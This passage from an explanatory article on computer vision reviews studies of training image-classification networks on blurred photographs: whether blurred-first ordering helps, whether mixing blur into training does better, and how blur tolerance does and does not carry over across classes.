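The blur was severe, equivalent to σ = 14 in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The network scores about 93% on sharp images, so missing detail can account for at most about 13 points of the original 73-point loss. However, CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes, and the test used the same blur as training.

The loss of accuracy on sharp images depends on the share of training images that are blurred. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that blurring 10% of the training set had little effect on accuracy on sharp test images. As they increased the share, with a blur of σ = 1 or 2, they report a "drop around 20%", which could mean a drop of 20 percentage points or a drop to 20%. Either reading is a good reason to blur only a small share of the training set.

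### Does the order matter?

Researchers in this debate agree that training on blurred photographs helps a network classify blurred test photographs. They disagree about whether the network benefits from seeing the blurred photographs first, as a baby does, or only from seeing them at some point in training. Comparing blurred-then-sharp training with sharp-only training can't settle this, because both the order and the contents of the training set differ.

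Katzhendler and Weinshall added the missing control to the face experiment, a network trained on sharp and blurred faces mixed together. It did better than the blurred-then-sharp network at every blur level they tested. They also trained one network for 500 passes on the mixed faces, and another for 250 passes on blurred faces alone followed by the same 500 passes on the mixed faces. The second network did worse despite its extra training. They suggest that early training on blurred faces leaves the network at a bad starting point for later training.

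Katzhendler and Weinshall also tested whether features learned from blur are useful for tasks other than recognizing the same faces. They used each network's features to classify new faces, indoor scenes and flowers. The features from sharp-only training did better than those from blurred-then-sharp training, even though the sharp-only networks' filters covered smaller areas.

For objects, training on blurred images first doesn't seem to give a network lasting tolerance of blur. Yoshihara and colleagues started training an AlexNet at σ = 4 and reduced the blur by one pixel every ten passes, using sharp images for the last 20. Averaged over eight runs, it was barely better on blurred photographs than a network trained only on sharp ones. The network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp images did about as well as people. They tried other learning rates and longer training, but no schedule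 did significantly better. With 1,000 classes, the blurred start gave no advantage. Mixing still helped, but mainly for blurs close to the one used in training, so the close match with people may depend on having only 16 classes.

Two other teams had already failed to reproduce the benefit for objects. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, found that networks stayed tolerant of blur only if the training set continued to include blurred images. In earlier experiments, Jang and Tong found that a network trained first on blurred objects could recognize them, but lost this ability soon after the photographs became sharp, as it learned to use finer detail. Networks trained the same way on faces kept the ability. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a 2025 paper from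 Vogelsang's group, now claims the benefit "at least in the domain of face recognition".

However, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) report in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* that training first on blurred images helped a CNN learn the broad categories in ecoset. Starting with blur could improve category learning even if the network later forgets how to handle blurred images.

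The most relevant evidence that order matters comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained a network with DVD-B's acuity, contrast and colour settings shuffled in time. After the first 20 months of simulated age, the network with the natural order made more shape choices than the shuffled one, across three runs of each. Order therefore seems to affect whether a network relies more on shape than on texture.

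But they report only shape choices for the shuffled network, not its accuracy on blurred photographs. Their networks also kept receiving some blurred photographs through the routine augmentations after the diet's own blur had faded, which may be why DVD-B could still handle blur. A version trained without that augmentation made about as many shape choices, but they don't give its accuracy under blur either. A useful next experiment would be to train networks in natural and shuffled order without the augmentation, and test both on blur. Until someone does this, the evidence favours mixing blurred photographs into the training set, at least for objects.

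### Where people are still ahead

A network can match people on blurred photographs and still work quite differently. Yoshihara and colleagues found that blur training did not improve their mixture-trained AlexNet's accuracy on photographs with alternate tiles covered in grey, which people recognise well. The network also did worse than people on photographs filtered to keep only a band of fine detail, and it made only slightly more shape choices than an ordinary AlexNet.

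They also tested whether a network that has learned to handle blur in some classes can handle it in others. They trained AlexNets on sharp and blurred photographs of the 16 classes, but left out either the blurred or the sharp photographs for one class or for eight classes. Random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

| Left out of training | Accuracy on the photographs of the kind left out | Accuracy on the same kind in the other classes |
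|---|---|---|
| Blurred, one class | 19% | 78% |
| Blurred, eight classes | 5% | 87% |
| Sharp, one class | 15% | 81% |
| Sharp, eight classes | 3% | 90% |

Yoshihara and colleagues note that 19% is three times the score from guessing, so a little of the tolerance carries over, but the score is still very low. One likely reason is that the network learned to use blur to rule out classes. If none of the blurred training photographs shows a bear, it can learn that a blurred picture is never a bear. That would explain why the scores with eight classes left out are below chance. It also fits the activity in the network's middle layers. With one class left out, their responses to the sharp and blurred versions of a picture were almost as similar for that class as for the others, so the features had largely carried over even though the network still misclassified most of that class's blurred pictures.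 It is therefore safer to spread blurred training photographs over all the classes.
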